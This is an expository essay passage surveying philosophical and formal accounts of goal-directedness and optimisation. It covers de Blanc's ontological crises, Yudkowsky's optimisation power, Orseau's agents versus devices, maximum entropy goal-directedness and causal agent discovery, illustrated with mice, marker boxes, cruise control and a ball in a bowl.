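An agent's beliefs may use categories that are missing from the modeller's description. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of a goal that differs from a function, in which freshwater plankton move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton respond to light and tend to keep its intensity constant. Natural selection probably favoured a benefit that varies with light, which Okasha suggests may be escape from predators. A modeller who recorded only the distance to the nearest predator would have no variable for the light the plankton are tracking.

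de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies a closely related problem, in which an agent replaces its own model of the world. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to evaluate a state. One way around this is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about changes in the world, and perceptions are only a proxy for them.

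De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. A second map translates old states into new ones. To choose the maps, one translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, translates the prediction back and compares it with the new model's prediction. The best pair of maps minimises the differences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, in both directions and for the agent's observations as well as its movements.

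He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program that started from random maps and improved them step by step found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave these translations:

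| New cell | Translation into the old corridor | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | cell 2 or cell 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's actual goal was old cell 4, which the method maps to the right end of the new corridor, as most people would expect. This goal is easy to carry over because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc doesn't consider. "Be in the third cell" started as a target set with one member, but it becomes a utility function with an intermediate value. That value comes from how the two models line up, and the agent may never have had any attitude towards a cell halfway between its second and third.

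De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two end cells, but the new middle cell translates back to itself only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise almost always to a neighbouring cell.

A modeller could use the same method to express an agent's goal in the modeller's own terms, but only if their models have the same inputs and outputs. De Blanc assumes this and leaves the replacement of sensors for later work, but a biologist and a plankton share very few sensors. He also calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Most importantly, the method starts from an old model and a utility function that someone has already written down, whereas an outsider studying a plankton has to find both.

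### Two readings of one voltage

Finding them would be hard even with complete access to the system. A modeller who opens the faulty box and measures every voltage finds a stored 7 and a sensor whose reading is always one more than the number of the marker's cell. The modeller could interpret 7 as cell 7, in which case the box wants cell 7 and falsely believes the marker is there. Or the modeller could interpret 7 as cell 6, in which case the box wants cell 6, correctly believes the marker is there and has succeeded. Okasha's distinction between what makes something goal-directed and how people can tell doesn't remove this difficulty, because the modeller already knows every physical fact about the box and still has to choose an interpretation.

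The box with the counter has a similar problem. The modeller can reverse the interpretation, so that the signal "right" is evidence that the lamp is on the left and the box is rewarded for moving away from it. The arithmetic is the same and both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions still hold, so the box can be read as seeking the lamp or as avoiding it. The reversed reading looks perverse because it makes the box's beliefs mostly false in a room with a real lamp and a sensor that usually points towards it. But if modellers could attribute only true beliefs, they could not describe Alice or the hopeful cat. They need some standard for how much error to allow, and the machine's internal states don't supply one. Without further limits on the goal, the test may exclude very little, since a reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal.

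The internal-search definition depends on similar choices, because someone has to decide which stored quantity is the objective and what it refers to. Researchers who train probes to read a language model's internal states also have to decide which concepts to look for.

A system's internal structure still limits what a modeller can reasonably attribute to it. A sensor with two voltages can't support eight categories, and clockwork that runs for four ticks and stops has nothing that could represent the marker's position. But the internal structure can't settle the disagreement over the faulty box. Suppose the engineer adjusts the sensor so that its reading matches the number painted on the cell. Both modellers will predict that the marker now stops at cell 7, but they will disagree about whether the engineer has repaired the box or broken it.

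## Testing for a target by prediction

Predictions can show whether it was worth attributing a target to the adjusted box, but they cannot settle the argument about that box. Under this test, we attribute a target to a system only if doing so predicts the system better than any rival description does, after a penalty for the complexity of the attribution.

*Measuring Optimization Power* compares two ways of sending someone a record of a system's behaviour. The first is to send every item. The second is to say what the system is aiming at and how good it is at achieving it, then send only the details the recipient couldn't have worked out from that. The target is worth mentioning if the second message is shorter, including the statement of the target. Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that avoids mentioning optimisation. For example, there is no need to say that a coin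 aims to land heads if "it always lands heads" predicts the same tosses.

Biehl and Virgo test for consistency instead of comparing predictions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that consistency alone excludes little. In their framework, the observer attributes to a system an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and an event in that environment that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely than the system's own. Every system has a permissible attribution, though it may be trivial.

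Requiring an attribution that makes the system's actual behaviour the only optimal one doesn't help much, because every deterministic system has such an attribution too. Clockwork that shifts the marker four times and stops could be described as a machine that thinks its chances of opening a safe depend on following exactly that routine. McGregor and colleagues consider this abundance a strength of their framework, since they want to allow observers choice in how they take the intentional stance. But the description involving the safe predicts nothing that "four shifts, then stop" doesn't, and it is longer.

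### Predictable outcomes and unpredictable actions

Yudkowsky thinks describing a system by its goal works better than describing its mechanism when the observer can't predict the system's intermediate steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. A car owner may not know which bolts a good mechanic will loosen, but still be confident that the car will start afterwards. In *Vingean Agency*, Demski (2022) names this kind of agency after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

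In the purest case, the observer believes that an expert knows everything the observer knows, and possibly more. The observer then expects the expert's actions to serve the expert's goals at least as well as the best plan the observer can think of. The observer has little need to track the expert's beliefs separately, because the observer's best estimate of them is whatever the observer already believes. If an expert at finding cheese turns left, the observer can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. The cat at the empty mousehole is the reverse case, because the observer knows more than the cat and has to keep track of the cat's false belief.

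A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared a pinball machine with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Someone who knows the probability of every bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but the reader said that a probability for each of Kasparov's choices isn't enough to predict the result of his game. This is true of a weaker player's probabilities, though the true probability of every move in every position, for both players, would be enough. A weaker player may think three moves equally likely because they can't see which is best. If they simulate the game by picking among the three at random, the simulated Kasparov will play no better than they do. Their prediction that Kasparov will probably win therefore contains information that their move-by-move guesses don't.

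Vingean agency disappears as the observer learns more. Demski says ants have very little of it from his perspective, because he understands how they find the food in his house. He can still adopt a more naive perspective in which the ants simply find the food, and this usually saves him effort. He places Yudkowsky's measure at one end of a spectrum, where the observer knows less than the agent, and Flint's basins at the other, where the observer can predict the whole system's trajectory. *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a similar spectrum of strategies for predicting a target, from using only its goals to simulating it.

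One reader didn't see why the disappearance should be a problem, since anyone who could track every molecule around a helium balloon would have no use for density or Archimedes' principle, and nobody concludes from this that something is wrong with density. Demski replied that his worry was about expected utility theory, which usually describes an agent from the viewpoint of someone who can already predict all its choices. He compared this to studying entropy without any uncertainty. Another reader suggested that the difference lies in computing resources, so the same system can look like an agent to an observer with few resources but not to one with many. The predictive test also depends on the observer's resources, because they limit which rival descriptions the observer can use, and whether a target is worth including depends partly on those rivals. It does not follow that nothing optimises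 relative to an all-knowing observer, as the earlier argument claimed.

### Choosing the target after the run

An observer who names the target after the run can always claim a perfect prediction. *Draft: Detecting optimization*, by Altair, compares this with a puzzle about coins. A fair coin is as likely to produce twenty heads as any other particular sequence of twenty tosses, yet anybody who saw twenty heads would conclude that the coin wasn't fair, because they have a rival hypothesis in mind. A coin that always lands heads is certain to produce the sequence, while a fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of doing so. Even if the observer starts by thinking the fixed coin 10,000 times less likely than a fair one, the twenty heads make the fixed coin about 105 times more likely.

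For a jumbled sequence, the observer could invent a coin that always produces exactly that sequence, which would also predict the tosses with certainty. But there are 1,048,576 such coins, one for each possible sequence, and before the tosses nothing favoured this one. If together they have a probability of 1 in 10,000, split equally, each starts at about 1 in 10 billion. The perfect prediction raises the invented coin's probability only to about 1 in 10,000.

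The same calculation works for the box. Suppose one hypothesis is that the marker ends each run on a random cell, and the other is that the box always takes it to one fixed cell, which is equally likely to be any of the eight. If a single run ends at cell 6, that result had a probability of 1/8 under both hypotheses, since the fixed cell had a 1/8 chance of being cell 6. The likelihood ratio, one probability divided by the other, is 1, so the run provides no evidence of a target.

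Now suppose four runs all end at cell 6. Under the random hypothesis, the probability of this is (1/8)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 4,096. Under the fixed-cell hypothesis it is still 1/8, because the first run determines the other three. The result is therefore 512 times as likely if the cell is fixed. For an observer who began with a 1 per cent belief in a fixed cell, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 512 to 99, a probability of about 84 per cent.

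Yudkowsky describes such reasoning as bookkeeping. Some of the evidence goes to supporting the assumption that there is an optimiser, some to working out its target, and some to working out its power. He calls the remainder "epistemic profit". Here the four runs give 12 bits of evidence against the random hypothesis. Identifying the cell takes 3 bits and overcoming the initial doubt takes about 6.6, which leaves about 2.4.

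That calculation assumed a box that never misses. Suppose instead that its reliability is unknown, with every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible beforehand, and that misses fall evenly on the other seven cells. Four successes in a row then have a probability of 1/5 instead of 1, which lowers the net evidence in favour of a target by 2.3 bits, to about a twentieth of a bit. The probability of a target falls to 51 per cent. A fifth run to cell 6 would raise it to about 87 per cent.

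These runs don't show that the box wants anything, because random stopping was the only alternative considered. The dip in the row would explain the runs just as well, and so would the clockwork if every run started at cell 2.

Altair's general solution treats every computer program as a competing hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. This can detect patterns that people miss. Ten thousand coin tosses that matched the binary digits of pi would look random to almost everyone, but if a program that prints those digits takes a thousand bits, it is nine thousand bits shorter than a list of the tosses. Altair also gives a reason to expect targets to have fairly short descriptions. If an optimiser stores its ranking of states, the ranking has to fit inside the optimiser, which is only part of the state. This seems right, but a long random password also fits inside a computer, so a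 target can be much simpler than the world and still need a long description.

Yudkowsky claimed that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". A reader objected that the measure uses a tail probability, which is the chance of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, while updating requires the probability of the actual outcome itself, with and without an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts.

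The reader allowed that the measure might work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose an optimiser's score, rounded down, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. It would then score 10 about once in 100 attempts, while chance alone would do so about once in 2,048, so a score of 10 favours an optimiser by about 20 to 1. Each further bit doubles that ratio. Under this assumption the measure does track the strength of the evidence, but 10 bits still favour an optimiser by far less than 1,024 to 1.

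### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues build mechanical rivals into the calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a rule that turns its past inputs and outputs into probabilities for its next output. They call it an *agent* if the observer describes it by a utility function and assumes that it usually takes one of the best actions for that function. The same system can have both descriptions. To compare them, one averages the probability that all the devices give to a run, weighting each device by its prior plausibility, and does the same for the agents. If M<sub>d</sub> and M<sub>g</sub> are these averages and each class starts with a probability of one half, then

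P(agent | run) = M<sub>g</sub>(run) ÷ (M<sub>d</sub>(run) + M<sub>g</sub>(run))

The averaging penalises each class for its flexibility. A class that could explain any run has to spread its weight over many members, and only the few that fit the actual run contribute much to the average.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent knows the map and wants one of the four balloons, but it sometimes errs. The calculation assumes that every error rate is equally plausible beforehand, as it does for the unknown reliability of the box.

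The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigned to the path. A lower number means a better prediction, and one unit equals about 1.44 bits.

| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents | Which description the path favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
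| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can change | Agent, but only if goals can change |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient to be recognisable. The thirty wasted steps count against the balloon being its goal, but the balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions to walls predicted the route even worse. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), because people often change their minds on the way somewhere. Allowing for a switch makes predictions slightly worse if none happens, but much better if one does.

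In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The published figures for this run are inconsistent, but all of them favour a device by at least 30 million to 1. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but argue that it seems less like an agent once somebody states the rule for turning. The result would be more convincing if the comparison had included an agent whose goal was to avoid walls. It included only agents that wanted balloons, so the result shows that the triangle wasn't after a balloon, but leaves open whether some other goal would have predicted its movements as well as the rule did.

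The random run shows a similar limitation. Its 92 per cent probability of being a device means only that the devices predicted the path less badly than the agents did. Treating each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die gives 138.63, which is better than either class, and makes the path about 20 times more likely than the average over devices does.

A more general version of the scheme includes every computable device, weighted by description length. A program that takes a goal and works out the best actions is itself a device, so the shortest mechanical description of an agent never needs to be longer than its goal plus a fixed planning program. A longer record of behaviour can't widen the gap between the length of the mechanical description and that of the goal beyond the length of the planning program. For AlphaGo's policy network, the mechanical alternative to "it wants to win at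 go" may therefore be a short program that searches through the game, rather than the network's long list of numbers. Such a program could take an absurdly long time to run. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, but this gives agents an unfair advantage because their planning time isn't counted. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice, which is a rather arbitrary correction.

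### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal improves predictions, instead of whether a system is an agent or a device. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and makes one move, left or right. The measure works as follows:

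1. The modeller chooses which variables are the system's decisions, and a utility function that it might be pursuing.
2. For every level of expected utility that the system could attain, the modeller finds the most random policy that attains it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. From this family, the modeller picks the policy π′ that best predicts the actual policy π.
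4. The score is the number of bits by which π′ predicts better than uniformly random choice.

For a decision d, made after observing s from among n options, the formula is

MEG(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ log₂ π′(d | s) − log₂ (1/n) ]

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, the modeller adds up their terms. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

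Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese side 80 per cent of the time, and cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The family consists of imaginary mice that each go to the cheese side with some fixed probability, and the one with 80 per cent predicts best. The score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. This equals 1 − H(0.8), where H(0.8) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because knowing about the cheese doesn't help predict which way the mouse turns.

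MacDermott and colleagues prove, among other properties, that adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its utility, lacks this property. It gives the mouse an 88 per cent probability of choosing the cheese if the utilities are 1 and −1, and 98 per cent if they are 2 and −2. The new measure avoids this because it covers every level of competence.

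The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. Without that change, the score is never below zero, and its maximum is the number of bits needed to specify all the decisions. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the single best or single worst policy for the utility function. A policy can therefore score higher on a long task than on a short one, because a long task offers more opportunities to see evidence of a goal.

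Another result is that if eating cheese is the only way the mouse's move affects how full it gets, the mouse must score at least as highly for a goal about cheese as for any goal about fullness. This helps with detecting goals, because evidence of a distant goal shows up in the steps towards it. But it also means a high score for cheese can't show that cheese is the mouse's ultimate goal.

When the utility function is unknown, the modeller tries many and keeps the highest score. The formula includes no penalty for this choice. If an observer treats the marker's final cell as the box's decision and estimates the score from a single run that ends at cell 6, a utility function that favours cell 6 gets the full 3 bits. The likelihood calculation gave the same run no weight, because it subtracted 3 bits for naming the cell. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the danger that some peculiar utility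 function will fit any behaviour. They therefore let utilities depend only on chosen variables other than the system's actions, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions does not help with the box, because the final cell records its decision.

The formula compares the proposed target only with uniformly random choice. A mouse that turns towards the stronger smell by reflex scores a full bit, and so does one that thinks about cheese, so the measure doesn't test Yudkowsky's condition that no better description is available.

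MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which wind may push the system towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The scores for the official goal were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, in natural units. The score mostly fell because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. When a neural network searched for the utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 35, since the policy kept going to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. With one goal square, the search scored only 34.3. A perfect search that could represent the official goal would have scored at least 37.8, so a low score may only mean that the search missed the right utility function.

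Adding random moves reduced the scores too. With errors in a tenth of the moves, the official goal scored 2.4 and the best goal found by the search scored 26.1. One likely reason is that costly mistakes are rarer than harmless ones in the family in step 2, whereas these policies made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because such a measure captures only how well a formal model fits a system. They also ask how precisely anyone can specify a goal, and they test the measure on altered versions of the mouse.

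In the first version, there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good at obtaining it. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. All policies have the same expected utility, so the family in step 2 contains only the uniformly random policy, which can't predict better than itself. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that the measure makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They argue in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. All behaviours do score equally, but a score of 0 means that none of them is goal-directed towards the cheese. The stone in their other example, which craves cheese but cannot move, scores 0 for the same reason.

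A score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze, like Scheffler's cat at a hole without a mouse, gets the same score as one that wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a goal may exist without such evidence. For language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to address this problem by judging behaviour against an agent's internal beliefs as well as the facts.

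The next version replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the earlier proposition may or may not cover this, depending on what it means to affect a utility function. Their doubt about the wording is reasonable, because the proposition concerns decisions with no causal path to the utility, and a modeller might well draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its final position. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true here with or without the arrow. The score is therefore 0 again, which is correct because the mouse's movements can't reveal whether it wanted to be swallowed.

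The proposition doesn't resolve the case of two mice that can each smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and that choose where to go simultaneously. A causal diagram of this contains a loop, which the measure doesn't allow. Part of the trouble is the description, because a mouse can't see a choice the other is still making. If one mouse moves first, that loop disappears, but when the second sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy still depends on the other's, and the work of solving such games can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

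A modeller can sometimes score one mouse without solving the game. Suppose there is cheese at both ends, and two mice that go to the same end fight and get none. One mouse picks an end by chance, and the other watches and goes to the opposite end. A modeller who leaves out the first mouse sees the second go left half the time for no apparent reason, and gives it a score of 0. If the modeller includes the first mouse's choice among the things the second observes, the second scores 1 bit. This treats the first mouse's habits as part of the environment, which works only while those habits stay fixed. If the first mouse would learn to bluff once the second began responding to its choices, the modeller would have the wrong expected utilities for every policy the second mouse hadn't yet tried.

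## Testing for a target by intervening

Suppose one box has jammed with its marker at cell 6, and another steers its marker to cell 6. As long as nobody touches them, they produce identical records. "The marker stays at 6" predicts both perfectly, so comparing predictions gives no reason to attribute a target to either box, however long we watch. We can tell them apart within a few ticks by moving each marker to cell 3, because the jammed box leaves its marker there and the other brings it back to 6.

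The observer could use the new run in a predictive test like any other. The run might never have happened by itself, and the observer can choose it so that the rival descriptions predict different results. But it is hard to know what to change. For example, moving the marker away from cell 6 doesn't distinguish the steering box from a row that dips at that cell, because a loose marker would roll back too.

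### A fixed end and a varying path

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compares how iron filings and Romeo respond to an obstacle. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever, although going round the edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path that leads to the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

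James's second comparison is between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, but a frog in the same position searches until it finds its way down and around the rim. The frog has to move away from the surface in order to reach it, which the bubbles never do.

James treated this as a test for mind, and reported that physiologists had applied it to frogs. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would not do this, since pulling the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James quoted the argument without judging whether it succeeds. The argument looks weak, because acid that stays on the skin might set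 off a second reflex. The experimenter could tie down the left leg as well and see what the frog tries next, but a frog with enough reflexes would keep passing such tests until it had no untried reflex left.

Romeo, too, would eventually run out of ways around the obstacles. The forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* answers that a thing is more like an optimiser the more starting conditions and obstacles it can cope with. That makes the test a matter of degree, which seems right, but counting obstacles isn't enough, because a thing can get round an obstacle without having anything that resembles a wish to reach the place it ends up. A river blocked by a landslide, for example, rises until it spills over the lowest point of the barrier, and may then reach the sea by a valley it has never used before.

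### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the idea an engineering form in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They studied an object by its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and by how that output depends on its input (any outside event that modifies the object). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and a goal.

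Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour requires *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. They contrasted this with a machine set to run into a lamp without any signal from the lamp altering its course. An observer can distinguish the two by moving the lamp after the machine has started. A machine with feedback will turn, while one without it will arrive where the lamp used to be. The same test would show that the clockwork that shifts the marker four cells and stops has no feedback, because moving the marker halfway through a run doesn't change what the clockwork does next.

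Feedback of this kind lets a system hold a result steady by varying its actions. *The Things We Do* explains the idea with a car's cruise control. The example also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong intervention. One car has cruise control set to 100 kilometres an hour, and another has a throttle jammed in a position that gives the same speed on a flat road. If a gust speeds both cars up, both return to 100, the second because air resistance grows with speed and slows the car until it balances the engine again. When the road climbs, the first car opens its throttle and stays close to 100, while the second settles at a lower speed.

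The gust changed only the car's state, but the hill changed the speed that a given throttle position produces. A similar change distinguishes the steering box from the dip. Tilting the whole row moves the lowest point, and the loose marker moves with it, but a steering box with a strong enough motor still brings the marker to cell 6.

### The ball in the bowl

Philosophers after the war tried to define goal-directedness by this kind of compensation. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), required an earlier condition to affect both the environment and the system's response, so that the response suits the environment across a range of values of that condition. In the car example, the slope of the road changes the force needed to hold the speed and, through the speed sensor, the force the engine supplies. The two forces match on every slope the engine can manage, but with the throttle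 jammed they match only on a flat road.

Ernest Nagel gave a related account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He considered a system in a state G that depends on several variables. On his account, the system is goal-directed towards G if a change in one variable that would by itself destroy G causes changes in the others that preserve or restore it.

The standard objection is that a ball in a bowl seems to meet this condition. If someone pushes the ball up the side, a force brings it back. Almost anything with a stable resting place behaves similarly, and few people would say that a pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down. Nagel replied that the compensating variables must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment doesn't restrict the values the others could have at that moment. A car on a steep slope could have its throttle open or closed. But gravity and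 the slope of the bowl fix the force on the ball at each point, so the force isn't a separate variable that compensates for the ball's displacement.

This reply depends on describing the ball by its displacement and the force on it. Physicists more often describe a ball by its position and velocity, which are independent, since a ball at any point in the bowl could be moving at any speed in either direction. If this ball is pushed to the right, it acquires a velocity to the left, which brings it back, so under that description it appears to satisfy the condition.

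The cruise control also has to pass the test, and it isn't obvious that it does. While it is working, the car's speed and recent history determine the throttle position, just as the ball's position determines the force. Nagel has to mean that the throttle position could have been different if the control had been different. But the force on the ball could also have been different if the bowl had been flatter.

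The remaining real difference is in how the link is made. A mechanic can cut the wire from the speed sensor and leave the engine, throttle and hill unchanged, but nobody can remove the force that returns the ball without changing the bowl or gravity, which are most of the system. This difference concerns how separable the parts are, and a system might have a goal without having neatly separable parts. Flint's tree, for example, has no separate engine that could be disconnected.

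### Caps, livers, billiard balls and satellites

In 2018 Daniel Filan used two cases to challenge definitions of optimisation based on improbable outcomes. One is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle even though far more arrangements of the molecules would have some of them outside. *The ground of optimization* rejects the cap, like the rock on the beach, because its basin is no larger than its target. It also adds a test by intervention. If someone puts a single water molecule outside the bottle, nothing tends to bring it back. Flint admits that this is the same reason, since a system that brought the molecule back would have a basin larger than its target.

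Filan's other case is a person who works to make money. The person would earn nothing without a liver, so a measure that compares the world with and without the liver seems to imply that the liver is optimising for income. Flint treats the person and the economy together as the optimising system and, as with the tree, declines to say which part does the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the fuel pump is a car's true "engine of locomotion".

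Filan later said this wasn't his point. He thought a liver clearly was an optimiser, since it performs various tasks fairly reliably and helps keep conditions in the body stable. He had been asking whether it optimises the person's *income*, and his answer was no.

Intervention supports Filan here. Removing the liver shows only that the person's income depends on it. To test whether the liver is steering towards income, an experimenter would have to change something that affects income and see whether the liver compensates. If an employer halves the person's wages, the person may look for another job, but the liver will carry on as before. The liver does compensate for changes in blood sugar, storing sugar after a large meal and releasing it between meals. An experimenter can therefore learn something definite about one part of an optimising system, even if Flint is right that the system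 can't always be divided into an engine and an object. His warning still has some force, because hormones made in the pancreas control much of what the liver does, so "the liver regulates blood sugar" is shorthand for something that several organs do together.

Whether a billiard table counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition depends on how the target is described. Flint says the table isn't robust in any dimension, because moving a ball during play changes where all the balls come to rest. That is true if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls. But if the target is "every ball at rest", wherever the balls are, friction brings the table to that state from practically any combination of positions and speeds, even if someone moves a ball during play. This target is also much smaller than the basin, which includes all the states in which balls are moving. The table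 then meets Flint's definition in the same way as a ball in a valley, and he doesn't explain why this description of the target should be ruled out.

Stability depends on whether a deviation shrinks after the push, not on how small it is at first. A small push changes the satellite's orbit only slightly, but the new orbit persists unless something, such as a set of thrusters, corrects it. On the billiard table, the deviation grows with each collision.

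### Changing what actions do

The hill in the two-car example changed the effect of a given throttle position. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define agency. On its definition, an agent is a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any purpose-built plug, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could misclassify such a rock, because the comparison considers only what a system actually does.

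Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It steps left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse gets utility 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

The model contains three ordinary variables: the mouse's step, its position and its utility. The step affects the position, which affects the utility. Kenton and colleagues give each one a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The position's mechanism is p, the utility's is q, and the step's is the mouse's decision rule.

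Intervening on an ordinary variable means changing it on one occasion, for example by picking the mouse up and putting it on the left. The mouse has no chance to adapt. Intervening on a mechanism means making a lasting change, such as keeping the cheese mostly on the left in every trial from now on, so that the mouse can learn about it. The experimenter then watches many trials, after the mouse has finished learning, to see what its rule has become. The best rule depends on both settings:

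| Chance of landing on the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese after stepping right | Chance of cheese after stepping left | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The discovery procedure doesn't assume that the mouse is an agent or that it wants cheese. It works as follows:

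1. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one and sees whether the other changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow. This reveals, among other things, that changing either p or q changes the mouse's rule.
2. The experimenter checks whether the mouse responds to something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the mouse gets its reward, wherever it is standing. The mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The utility has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the response to q passes this check.
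3. The experimenter checks that the mouse adapts because of what its steps do. Suppose an assistant carries the mouse to a random square after every step. The cheese may still be mostly on the left or mostly on the right, but the mouse's rule no longer depends on which.
4. An arrow between mechanisms that survives the check in step 2 and disappears in step 3 is a *terminal* arrow. The variable whose mechanism it starts from is a utility, and the variable whose mechanism it points to is a decision. Anything else is chance.

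Here the only terminal arrow runs from the utility's mechanism to the mouse's rule. The procedure therefore labels the step as a decision, the cheese as its goal, and the position as a variable in between.

This test separates the mouse that follows the smell by reflex from the mouse that thinks about cheese, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure could not do. Suppose the experimenter lets both mice smell the cheese and makes the ice so slippery that each step usually carries a mouse the opposite way. A mouse that learns from the results will start stepping away from the smell. The reflex mouse will keep stepping towards it and missing the cheese.

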